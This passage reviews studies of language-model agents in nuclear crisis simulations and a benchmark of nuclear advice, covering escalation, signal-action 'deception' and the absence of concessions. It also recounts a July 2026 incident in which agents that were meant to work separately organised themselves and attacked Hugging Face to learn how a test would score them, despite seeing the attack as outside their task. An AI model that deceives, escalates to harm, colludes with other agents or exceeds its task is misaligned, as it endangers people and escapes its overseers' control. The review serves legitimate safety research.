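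Military capacity also rose under every model, even though countries could disarm. Rivera and colleagues describe this as arms-race dynamics. Some agents' reasoning fits that description. GPT-3.5, for example, cited a rival's new nuclear weapons before attacking it. But rising averages don't show that countries were responding to each other, because countries that bought more weapons every day regardless of their rivals would produce the same curve.

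Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but their study had no human players. They suspect, but did not test, that models learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which deals more with how conflicts grow than with how they end.

### Payne's two leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models into longer and more detailed crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other had a much larger army.

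In each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next action, and then chooses a signal and an action. The signal is the model's stated intention, and the action may differ from it. Both sides act at the same time.

The actions come from a ladder of 30 options. Payne based it on the work of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described escalation as a climb from one rung to the next. The models saw a description of each option but not its number.

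| Value | Options | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Surrender, withdrawals, a symbolic concession |
| 0 | 1 | Both armies' return to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions, border raids, all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 950 | 5 | Limited nuclear strikes, threats to destroy cities |
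| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chooses the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ends the game. To simulate accidents, when a model chooses an action at 125 or above, the software has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving that action up by one to three rungs. Only the side whose action was moved is told that it was an accident.

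### Nuclear use, signals and threats

Payne reports that at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent). He told Axios that the agents did this routinely (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary by his university, King's College London, gives the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes.

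The paper counts every action at 450 or above as nuclear use, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat although nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games in which nobody fired later, the number of games with actual use would be 17, which is still most of them.

The gap between signals and actions was meant to reveal deception. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. At the bottom of the escalation ladder, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched its signals, but in the middle, 70 per cent were more aggressive than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

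The way he measured this may account for some of the pattern. A signal matches an action if the two are within 50 points of each other, so a model can announce a diplomatic protest (3), send troops across the border (50) and still count as honest. Most nuclear rungs are 100 points or more apart, so going a single rung beyond the signal usually counts as deception. It is also unclear whether a false signal could fool an opponent. According to one part of the paper's appendix, signals are a way to communicate before acting, but according to another, a player sees its opponent's signal only on the next turn, along with the action. If the second account is right, a false signal could only affect a model's reputation.

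Threats usually failed to make opponents back down. Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent). Opponents de-escalated less often after a model had used nuclear weapons or made a threat at the top of the escalation ladder, 14 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 18 per cent by another.

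He concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, but the count of 285 threats doesn't quite show that, because the 208 cases without de-escalation include some in which the opponent carried on as before. He also gives no figure for how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that also happened about 27 per cent of the time, the threats had no effect in either direction. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, so the result mostly shows how opponents treat a player that bluffs.

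No model chose any of the eight options below zero. Models that were losing sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never made even a symbolic concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had to end after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

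| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without | Average action with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but it reached 450 or above in every game that had one. In a contest over mining rights, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, noted that it would have no later turn to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training to avoid harm set a high threshold for violence but not an absolute ban. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

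The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne did not run each scenario both with and without one, as a proper test would. The games without a deadline were about alliances and shifts in world power. Those with a deadline included one in which the leader learns that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and one in which defeat would end the regime. These are stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons than a declining reputation. The mining contest is better evidence for the effect of time, since GPT-5.2 waited until the last turn and gave the lack of further turns as its reason.

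Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and the accident rule raised both actions to 1000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that one of the paper's charts counts these as GPT-5.2's behaviour, though Payne explains the accidents in the text. The objection to the chart is fair, but a model that chooses 950 has accepted some risk of an accident.

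Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponent, but none did, and opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Did the game reward escalation?

The rules gave models good reasons to escalate. The side that takes the higher action gains territory, so a model that offers a symbolic concession (−5) while its opponent launches a full-scale assault (80) loses more than one that stays at zero. Threats against cities count as only 350 until one side has used nuclear weapons, so a small nuclear strike makes later threats more effective. The models did not see these numbers, but after every turn they saw who had gained territory and could learn from it.

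The briefings also discouraged compromise. In the alliance scenario, the leader learns that allies will defect if the country looks weak. In the first-strike scenario, hesitation means annihilation. In the regime scenario, the leader reads about the taboo on nuclear weapons and is then told to consider all options. Few models would be likely to make concessions under these conditions. Testing whether models can compromise would require at least some scenarios in which compromise leads to a better outcome.

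Payne anticipated part of this objection. He points out that each model played both countries, and that different models behaved differently under the same briefing. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear alert (125), while Claude and Gemini reached 850. So the choice of model matters, and the game does not force players to escalate. But models would still differ under rules that pushed them all to escalate, so these differences don't answer the objection that the rules favour escalation.

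Another problem is the lack of human players. Two critics argue in *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, that calling games between models wargaming is a "category error", because wargames exist to study how people think. They accept that such games can teach researchers about the models. Payne's position is similar, since he wants researchers to find out where models reason like people before using them to study crises.

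Some evidence suggests that models are more aggressive than people. In a 2024 game about a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could respond more aggressively than national-security experts. But that game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether experts in Payne's crises would have used nuclear weapons less often.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support most of the detailed comparisons. For instance, his evidence on how quickly two trusted opponents escalate comes from one game per model. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, as Live Science noted in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

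### A larger test without an opponent

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected far more data by asking models for one decision at a time. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and at Scale AI, which also works on military software. In each of their 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state. It can recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each version of each scenario five times.

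Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results arises because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. If each player used them at random in 2 per cent of turns, at least one player would use them in about 45 per cent of 15-turn games, which is still well below what Payne found. The rest of the gap may come from having an opponent, the deadlines or the way his game awards territory, and neither study can separate these possible causes.

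Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise for any model was 8.3 points. These modest effects are slight evidence that alarming briefings don't fully explain GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games, although his briefings were much longer and more forceful. The country being advised mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States.

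The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. Payne's games were all in English, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. It is therefore risky to treat a model's tendency to escalate as a fixed trait.

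### Agents that organised themselves

In a real incident in July 2026, agents formed a loose hierarchy that nobody had designed. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated test would score them. One agent emerged as a coordinator and gave roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. The agents it chose often delegated parts of the work to others. This coordinator mostly directed earlier projects, and another agent became an important coordinator of the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the peak quickly joined in.

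### From co-evolution to escalation

Agents that keep adapting to each other will do each other more and more harm only if they are rivals, their adaptation makes them stronger instead of cycling through the same strategies, they use that strength for more harmful acts, and no authority is there to stop them.

Attacker-defender training provides good evidence that rivals can adapt to each other. The crisis games provide much less, because the models kept no memory between games. Within a game, each model could see its opponent's last five signals and actions, but this helped it adapt only a little. Opponents did notice a change in GPT-5.2 when games had a deadline. They rated its resolve as highly credible 67 per cent of the time in those games, against 43 per cent in games without one. But Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

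Adaptation can also make agents stronger, as it did in Core War, even though the programs sometimes evolved in cycles. But the countries in Rivera and colleagues' simulations grew stronger only by buying weapons, which requires no adaptation.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents do more harm as they get stronger. Core War programs could do nothing worse to each other as they improved, and attacker-defender training is meant to make the defender safer. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back when there was no deadline and used or threatened nuclear force when there was one. The model and its weapons were the same in both cases, so greater strength doesn't explain the difference. In Diplomacy, too, models broke promises under instructions to dominate the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did use their abilities for harm, but they were not responding to an attack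 by a rival.

The way people set up a system determines whether an authority can step in. The crisis simulations had no allies, courts or superiors that could overrule a leader. Real states have such checks, and Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements offer less protection against harmful actions short of nuclear use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. They had words for stopping each other, such as "VETO" and "STOP", but used them to manage shared equipment.

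Each part of the argument has some support, but from different systems. Researchers could test the whole argument by letting models learn from one crisis to the next, offering them peaceful options that benefit them, and comparing them with models that don't learn. If the learning models chose more harmful actions, that would be evidence that rivalry itself causes escalation.

### Would a command tree hold agents back?

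Each country in these simulations had a single agent in charge, so none of them shows what a command tree would do. That may depend heavily on how the leader at the root uses its advisers' recommendations. Suppose three advisers each recommend a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other. A leader that makes the threat if any of them recommends it will do so 49 per cent of the time. One that needs a majority will do so 10 per cent of the time, and one that needs all three less than 1 per cent. If the advisers always make the same judgement, all three rules give 20 per cent. A tree can therefore restrain escalation, but only if the leader is willing to refuse and the advisers don't share the same errors.

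Armed forces are already planning for agents in such roles. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents that help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Days later, the department's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators that turn plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got in using language-model agents to combine battlefield data.

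She argues that a human at the top may not provide much control, because the agents below decide what information to collect and how to interpret it. For example, if two sensors report different speeds, an agent might decide that they are tracking one vehicle, not two. The officer then sees one vehicle and has little reason to question it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the related point that tools far below the top can affect nuclear decisions by amplifying the effects of other information. A hierarchy can therefore pass an alarming mistake upwards even if nobody in it wants to escalate. Neither source measures how often this would happen.

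The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence about orders passed down from coordinators. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the first coordinator, either directly or through other agents. But most agents did not need an order to join the attack, because they thought it would help the group, so a coordinator that refused to take part might not have stopped them. Activity fell sharply once the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended. However, many other agents' runs had also ended by then, and the attack had produced little of use to the group, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.
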